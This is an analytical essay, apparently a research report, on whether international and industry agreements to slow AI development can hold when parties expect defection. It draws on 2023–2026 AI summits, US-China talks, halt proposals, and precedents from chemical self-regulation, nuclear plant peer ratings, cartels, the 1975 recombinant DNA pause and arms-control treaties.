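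Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence of the two because it was longer and was not a response to a single failure that the company could repair in a few days. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic kept waiting after a rival had released a better model. The company would then lose customers and revenue by waiting, and a company that only wanted a good reputation would be more likely to end the pause.

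## International AI accords and proposed treaties

Governments have issued a declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of incidents. None of these accords limits how fast a country may develop AI. Researchers and one chief executive have proposed agreements that would limit this, and each proposal has to account for the possibility that a signatory will stop complying years later.

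### The summit declarations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories of its declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

| Summit | Who signed | Who declined | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Little beyond whether they met again |
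| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Whether they proposed thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Almost nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers | Almost nothing, because the initiatives are voluntary |

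The ministers in Seoul came closest to accepting an obligation that others could verify, because their work on thresholds had a deadline. The Paris statement set no thresholds, and nobody was penalized for the omission.

The two countries that refused to sign in Paris, Britain and the United States, had nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, while the US vice president warned the summit against excessive regulation. Neither said it expected the signatories to break their commitments, and the text contained little that a signatory could violate.

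### What a new president can undo

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that legally required AI developers to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

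No accord obliged the United States to keep the order, so revoking it broke no promise to another country. But a government that had slowed its own developers on the assurance that American developers faced similar scrutiny would have immediately lost that assurance.

This is weaker evidence about laws, since a president can't repeal an act of Congress alone. The steps that the US and Chinese governments took in 2026 rest on announcements, so a successor could drop them about as easily as Trump dropped the order. China changes its leaders less often, but it can reverse a policy without a contested vote, and outsiders may not find out for some time.

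### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The formal talks then lapsed for two years.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to resume intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date, and the US government at first issued no similar statement, as the think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

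Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced a clearer result, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gives the date of the exchange as "by November" and uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

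US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They did not commit to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

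Doubts about future compliance should do little harm to a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A country that reports an incident while its rival conceals one suffers some embarrassment and reveals some information, but it doesn't fall behind. Silence is the harder problem, because if China hears nothing for a year, it can't tell whether there were no American incidents to report or American officials chose not to report them.

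Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and competition between the two countries would not affect this. His claim about competition is plausible in peacetime, when neither side gains much by removing the human. In a war, the side that lets AI decide may act faster, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered an order or simply approved it. Each military might then remove its own officers from decisions because it expected the other to do so.

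### Why each side doubts the other

American officials cite theft and misuse as their main reasons for distrusting China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale. Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. Someone who holds these views will expect China to use a pause to catch up.

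Chinese officials see the United States as trying to hold their country back. After the Geneva talks in 2024, they said they had objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. CSIS reports that Trump said after the May summit that Xi had also brought up American cyberattacks on China. Someone who holds these views will expect an AI pause to keep China permanently in second place.

Each side's precautions confirm the other's fears. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington sees such controls as protection against a rival that may cheat, while Beijing sees them as evidence that the United States wants to win and not just to be safe. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new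 curbs and shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the truce. At the summit, Xi said that relations would keep improving only if both sides took concrete action on what they had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The governments may also want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China treated the earlier AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like past climate talks, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, so an AI agreement could fail even if both sides had complied with it.

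### Starting with small agreements

Amodei's September essay proposed that the United States and China begin by banning narrow, dangerous uses of AI and work up to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The main advantage of this sequence is that each earlier agreement is worth having even if the next one fails. For example, neither government wants terrorists to make a biological weapon with AI, so both would keep a ban on helping them even if they expected the speed limit to collapse. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no earlier round was worth cooperating in for its own sake, so the expectation of defection in the last round led players to defect in every round.

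Compliance with the early bans is limited evidence that a country will comply with the final speed limit. A country that planned to break the limit would have every reason to respect the bans, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Introducing the restrictions in stages gives negotiators practice and lets them test their inspectors, but it postpones the real test of trust until countries have the most to gain from cheating.

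Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks an agreement with China. The controls would protect Americans if China cheated, because a country with fewer chips would take longer to catch up. They also make a speed limit less attractive to China, which would have to accept it while behind and while the United States restricted its access to chips.

### A halt with no end date

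The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. It proposes an immediate halt to progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would maintain the halt until it was safe to continue, perhaps for decades.

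The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. To enforce the ban, the coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

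By a rough calculation, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in a month if each did 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in training. The same chips would need eight years for a run 100 times as large. A party could therefore break the rule with a small hidden cluster but would struggle to exceed the limit by much, which gives the other parties time to respond.

Better training methods could remove that protection. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a permitted run of 10^24 calculations would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 does today, more than twice what DeepSeek used. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. It relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find such research. This ban is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because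 a few researchers with an idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so there is no known last round, but the halt could still end in other ways. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and either country might abandon the halt if it came to believe it could build superintelligence safely. The agreement provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. These threats should work on smaller countries. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attempt by one to disrupt the other's project could start a war, so each might doubt that its rival would carry it out.

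They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without global enforcement, they estimate the pause would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. They acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Plan A and its restart in 2040

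In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from 2030, pause development in 2035, and restart it in 2040, when superintelligence arrives. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the group believes people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

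Plan A might seem to have the same flaw as the ten-round game, because everyone would know the date of the restart. If each country expects an open race in 2040, it wants to be ahead by the end of 2039, so it cheats before then. Its rival foresees this and cheats earlier still.

The argument is weaker for a pause than for the ten-round game, where cheating is as profitable in the last round as in any other. A country that cheats during a pause gains a head start, which is smaller the closer to the restart it begins. Suppose development resumes on 1 January 2040 and a country needs 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive lead. It must then begin by the start of 2039. But if faster AI research cuts the time needed to three months, it can wait until the end of September 2039. The restart date then offers much less protection, and the growth in computing power that shortened the response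 window in Gan's model would weaken Plan A too.

Much depends on whether inspections and joint rules continue after the restart. If they do, 2040 only raises the limit on how fast countries may develop AI, and a country caught cheating in 2039 still has something to lose. If they end, countries will spend the pause preparing to race, perhaps by stockpiling chips and saving their best ideas, even if none of them breaks the agreement.

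*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to deal with defection by making progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the computing capacity that the other had built since signing it. Each could do this with kill switches in the other's data centres, or each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. For example, the Americans could build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.

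Destroying the new capacity would reduce the trust that the agreement needs. In the earlier example of companies that all preferred restraint, each had to be two-thirds sure that the others would show it. If destroying the new capacity lowers the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the victim's from 0 to 1, each company needs to be only one-third sure.

Reversibility would also give future leaders a reason to stay in an agreement. One that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American inaugurations of 2033 and 2037. If each new administration had an 80 percent chance of keeping it, it would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both. A president who could cancel it with a signature, as Trump cancelled Biden's order, might hesitate if that also meant losing a decade's worth of data centres.

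However, nobody can destroy what researchers have learned. After a breakdown, the two countries would return to roughly their 2029 computing power but with better methods, so the new race could be faster than the one they had avoided. The switches could also tempt a country to strike first if it thought it could disable its rival's data centres and still protect its own.

Secret projects are another difficulty. The authors estimate that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and argue that a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This argument is good while the open projects are advancing, but after 2035 they stand still, and a covert project only has to pass them. A project that controlled all of the hidden 1 percent could do as much computing in five years as the world could do in 18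 days. That amount of computing might be harmless at the speed of research in 2026, but AI able to match the best human experts could make much better use of it.

*AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* argues that Plan A would also let more countries and companies catch up with the frontier. This should make the deal more acceptable to China, which would no longer have to settle for second place. But it would also remove the leader's safety margin over its followers. As in Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could overtake it much faster, so inspectors would have less time to find a breach.

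## Voluntary safety regimes in other industries

Companies in other industries have made voluntary safety promises for decades, and researchers have been able to judge some of the results. American chemical companies promised to pollute less but faced almost no penalty if they didn't, and they improved no faster than companies that had promised nothing. Nuclear operators inspect one another, and a bad rating can cost a company money or bring in the federal regulator. Their safety record has improved greatly, but they compete less with one another than AI companies do.

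### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

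King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

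King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data, from 1987 to 1996, covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The 130 to 160 companies in the programme owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

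The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, companies outside it reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. The gap between the two groups is not statistically significant when the analysis controls for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to reduce emissions than that it made them worse. It doesn't cover accidents, which the codes were also meant to prevent.

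Members could have done badly because careless companies joined for the good name (adverse selection), because nobody checked members' work (moral hazard), or because each member left the effort to the others (free riding). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses all three problems. There is some evidence of adverse selection, since companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to belong. But these companies had belonged from the start, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

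That stability is also weak evidence against a self-fulfilling collapse. If careful companies had kept their promises only as long as they expected others to, some might have left once they saw how little the others were doing. But leaving the programme also meant leaving the trade association, so they may have stayed and quietly done less. Weak monitoring is the simplest explanation for the neglect, because a company could ignore the codes at little risk whatever it expected of the others.

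The association later tightened the programme. In response to the research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that effective programmes often use outside checks, and discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Outside certification would make it harder for a company to pretend to comply, but it would do little to reduce emissions if the certifier checked only that the company had a management system and let it keep choosing its own targets.

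The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill viewed Responsible Care more favourably. Its 2011 report, in the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, cites an analysis that credits the programme's success more to peer pressure among executives than to the threat of expulsion. Any effect of peer pressure is barely visible in the emissions data from before 1997.

### Peer ratings at American nuclear plants

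Nuclear operators put much more pressure on one another. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO inspects every American nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at each site.

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the operators' chief executives and shows them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means problems serious enough for a shutdown, and when the commission reported, no site had received one since the late 1980s. One chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment" in an interview. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the interview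 from *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry.

At first INPO also sent its detailed inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that INPO was softening its criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said this led to franker discussions. But all the chief executives still see the grades at the same meeting, so each knows how the others are doing and knows that the rest know too. This gives the operators much of the reassurance that publication would, although the public has to take the system on trust. Under the White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, an AI company's auditor reports to that company's own board.

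A bad INPO grade also raises a nuclear plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer sees the grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover.

INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had found employees asleep at work. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately to further inspections, meetings and letters. The regulator then ordered a shutdown, and a panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

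The sanctions worked, but they took more than three years. That was soon enough for a badly run power plant because Philadelphia Electric could not use the delay to gain a decisive lead over other operators, whereas a frontier developer might use a similar delay to gain such a lead.

By about 2010 the American nuclear industry had reduced its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but Taylor and Wolak point to other changes in the same period. A few large companies took over many of the plants, for example, and regulators began to reward owners whose plants ran reliably. Since INPO's programme covers every American operator, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

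The operators also had little reason to defect. An accident at one plant could have led the government to close them all, and regulated prices limited what a company could earn by skimping on safety. An operator that expected another to be careless therefore had a reason to help it improve rather than become careless too. A reckless newcomer could not undercut them either, because running a reactor requires a federal licence.

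Taylor and Wolak warn that the payoffs have since changed because many reactors now sell power in wholesale markets, where prices can jump. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, so its owner makes $40 at an ordinary price of $55. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000, at which the owner would make $2,985, or about 75 times as much. An owner with doubts about a reactor's safety might then put off shutting it down, even though INPO's inspections were as thorough as before.

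The oil spill commission thought that oil companies could learn from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* described obstacles: oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators, have more trade secrets to protect and face more antitrust risk when they act together. AI companies face the same obstacles, and nobody needs a federal licence to train a frontier model.

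The commission also stressed that self-policing can't replace regulation, and gave two examples. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating coal ash after electricity companies offered a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. A weak promise can be worse than none if it leads a government not to act, although political opposition might have blocked the coal ash rules anyway.

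### How cartels hold together without courts

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict trade, usually by raising prices or limiting output. Cartels harm their customers, and most are now illegal in the United States and the European Union. They are relevant here only as evidence on self-enforcement, because each member can profit by secretly breaking an agreement that no court will uphold. Before the Second World War, companies outside the United States often signed cartel contracts that they believed to be legal but unenforceable, much like a joint AI pledge.

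*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews decades of research on cartels. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, and about five years was typical. Many broke up within a year, but others lasted for decades.

The theory of repeated games implies that larger cartels should be more fragile. Suppose n equal companies share a monopoly profit. A company that cheats takes all of it for one round, and after that nobody makes any profit. The lowest continuation weight that sustains cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), is then

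w ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain a cartel, two companies need to place a weight of at least 0.5 on future profits, six need 0.83 and ten need 0.9. Yet in one sample of American cartels, 64 percent of those with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 percent of the smaller ones. A likely reason is that large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them. Large cartels without one may have failed too early to appear in the sample.

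Researchers have also recorded what ended the cartels:

| Cartels studied | Cheating or disagreement | Outside competitors or substitutes | War, legal action or another outside shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 international cartels, 1920–39 | 24% | 16% | 61% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 (some had several causes) | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 50 cartels in 19 industries | Cheating under 10%, disagreement about 25% | Just over a third | About 25% |

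The last row separates cheating from open disagreement, such as disputes over each member's share when conditions changed. In that row, secret cheating ended far fewer cartels than outside competition did. An outsider that undercuts a cartel breaks no promise, and it has more to gain when the members hold back more. Similarly, a pause in AI development would give developers outside it time to catch up, even if everyone inside complied. This danger grows with time. In one study of American export cartels, those in their tenth year were at least 28 percent more likely to dissolve than those in their fifth.

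Cheating seldom ended these cartels, partly because members worked hard to detect it. Some cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so that no company could secretly cut its price. Members of a European cartonboard cartel sent regular reports on their orders, production and sales to a Swiss firm, which returned only the combined figures. Members can tell from such totals that something is wrong, but not who is responsible. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members compared their sales at the end of each year, and any company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less.

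This kind of repayment seems to work better than retaliation. In *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand varied. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though frequent cheating may have caused both the retaliation and the collapse.

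Members still needed to believe that someone could punish them for breaking an agreement. The American company Dow Chemical kept its agreement to leave certain markets for bromine products to German producers until war prevented the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating. Dow then began to sell in those markets.

Companies formed cartels even when the agreements had a fixed end date. British agreements before the war most often ran for three to five years, but companies could renew them, usually after changing the terms, so the end date was not necessarily the last round. If companies had known that it was, the proof for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma implies that they should have cheated from the beginning.

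All these figures probably make cartels look more durable than they are, because agreements that fail early leave few records. Suppose 60 of 100 agreements fail after six months and the other 40 last six years. If historians find records of all 40 long agreements but only 6 of the short ones, they will calculate an average life of 5.3 years, when the true average is 2.7. Many of the cartels are also in these samples because prosecutors caught them, and cartels that are never caught may be different.

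Evidence from voluntary safety regimes has a selection problem, because the regimes that get studied are mostly those that formed and lasted, such as Responsible Care in the chemical industry and INPO in nuclear power. Nobody can count the executives who considered a safety agreement but never proposed it because they expected competitors to break it. The number of recorded breaches is therefore a poor measure of how often expected defection prevents agreements.

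### The 1974–75 pause in recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The letter covered experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and others that used DNA from animal viruses. It called for an international meeting early the next year but proposed no inspections or penalties.

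About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards that matched the risk, while the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. He had reason to remember it favorably, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, but no serious breach seems to have been discovered. Everyone knew roughly when the planned meeting would take place, but this does not appear to have undermined the pause.

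One reason is that the scientists expected rules to follow, rather than a race. The letter asked them to wait until they understood the hazards better or could contain them, so the meeting did not guarantee that they could resume. A scientist who cheated in the final month could also still lose the respect of colleagues, unlike a player in the last round of a ten-round game, whom nobody can punish later.

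Scientists also had little to gain from cheating. The pause lasted seven months and left them free to do plenty of other valuable work. A scientist who broke it would have wanted credit for the results, but publishing them would have revealed the breach. An AI company could profit from a model trained during a pause without disclosing when or how it was trained.

Few laboratories had mastered the new techniques, so the field also had few potential newcomers. Some signatories of the scientists' letter were among the people best able to do the experiments, so they were giving up something themselves. Few signatories of the 2023 letter asking AI developers to pause for six months could have stopped a training run. Both letters asked for a temporary pause, but only the scientists' letter led to one.

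Competition increased once the research had obvious commercial value. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team then said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This breach occurred even though the rules were now written down and violators could lose federal funding, neither of which was true during the 1974 pause. A single breach is weak evidence, but it fits the simple models, in which a larger prize makes a promise harder to keep.

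## Arms control when parties expect expiry or withdrawal

Governments have limited some weapons for decades under treaties that had an end date or allowed any party to withdraw. Other agreements failed within a few years, and the Soviet Union violated one from the beginning. Some of these failures happened partly because governments expected others to defect, but more of them resulted from a crisis over Berlin, political change in Japan and deliberate deceit.

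### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing without signing anything. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, starting when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. Before the pause, all three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October, as Burr and Montford (2003) describe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The Soviet Union was still testing a few days after the talks began, according to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but it then stopped too.

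The American commitment formally ended on 31 December 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. The moratorium then continued without an end date for another 20 months.

American officials worried that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, and the CIA (1961) refers to an April 1961 estimate of that risk. But the Soviet Union could also prepare in secret, which the moratorium did not forbid, and then resume testing openly. It used the pause to build a site for explosions of up to about 100 megatons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). In 1960 it began digging tunnels there for underground tests (Nuclear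 Threat Initiative, *Underground Nuclear Testing at Novaya Zemlya*). American officials believed Soviet design work had never slowed, although the heavy build-up in the north had probably begun only in July 1961 (*Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*).

That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Kremlin meeting that he would end the moratorium. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet Union began testing on 1 September and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet tests began. In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists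 preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

The United States had made some preparations too. The *DMA Central File* records plans from 1960–61 to be ready to carry out about six of the most important tests within three to six months. After an unpromising Soviet note in June 1961, the defence secretary recommended that the government start preparing to resume testing (McNamara, *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*).

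Each side was therefore preparing for the other to resume nuclear testing. American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet leaders might have preferred the United States to resume first, but then had to decide whether to proceed alone when it seemed in no hurry. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* attributes the Soviet decision to military pressure for new weapons and the confrontation over Berlin.

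Expecting the other to defect gave each side a reason to prepare to test, which made the moratorium easier to break. But this was probably not the main reason it ended. The Soviet military wanted to test even if the Americans kept their word, and the Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a political reason to approve the tests.

The breach made later promises harder to make. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reports that Kennedy vowed never again to offer an uninspected moratorium, and wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests. His January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* also ruled out another indefinite moratorium.

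Even so, the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowed them underground. Any party may leave on three months' notice, but none of the original three has left.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

The three countries failed to agree on a complete ban largely because they disagreed about inspections. American negotiators at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later considered 8 to 10 enough, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

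*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a conflict between monitoring and security has prevented many agreements. Inspectors must see enough to catch a cheat, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. A country will refuse inspections that expose it to attack, and its rival will refuse an agreement without inspections.

In their model, the inspection an agreement needs depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed. As an invented example, suppose a secret weapons programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period. Success is worth 50 to the cheat, each attempt costs 1, and the cheat loses benefits worth 10 if inspectors catch it or the new weapon becomes obvious. If inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability τ, honesty pays when

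10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 50 × 0.1 − 1,

so τ must be at least one third. If the programme has a 20 percent chance of succeeding and everything else stays the same, τ must be at least 88 percent.

Suppose that any inspection regime with a τ above 60 percent would reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack. The parties can still reach the first agreement by choosing a τ between 33 and 60 percent, but they cannot reach the second, which requires a τ above 60 percent.

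This is another doubt about future compliance, but it concerns the inspecting country, which cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect inspection, a country would gain nothing by cheating that it could not have gained by arming openly, and an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

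The evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the first, between Iraq and the United States, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

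In the second case, between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, but checking air forces would have required inspections, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to help against Germany.

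Cold War talks on medium-range missiles failed in 1980–83, when the United States demanded inspections of nearly any site at any time. American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

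The history fits the theory well, but the INF case has another explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so Soviet leaders may have worried less about inspections because they already wanted an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's evidence shows that the problem is serious and recurrent. However, they chose cases that differed in period and type of weapon rather than a random sample, so we can't use their evidence to estimate what share of failed negotiations the problem explains.

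### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In the Washington treaty of February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. The parties agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. In the London treaty of April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan extended this pause to the end of 1936 and also limited their smaller warships.

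The Washington treaty would continue after 31 December 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, so everybody knew two years in advance when the limits would end.

| Navy | Before the limits ended | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ordered two battleships in July 1936 but did not begin building them | Began both on 1 January 1937, the first day it could |
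| United States | Began no battleships, but from 1934 built smaller warships and carriers towards its limits | Began its first new battleship in October 1937 |
| Japan | Built cruisers heavier than it declared, and support ships that it could convert into aircraft carriers | Began the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the old size limit, in November 1937 |
| France | Began two large battleships in 1935 and 1936 that took it over its allowance | Began a third in January 1939 |
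| Italy | Began two battleships in 1934 that were each more than 5,000 tons over the limit | Began two more in 1938 |

The governments did prepare for the limits to end. Japan's naval staff asked for designs for giant battleships in October 1934, before Japan gave notice. But Britain and the United States did not start building battleships as soon as they knew the limits would expire, although the logic of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma suggests that they would have.

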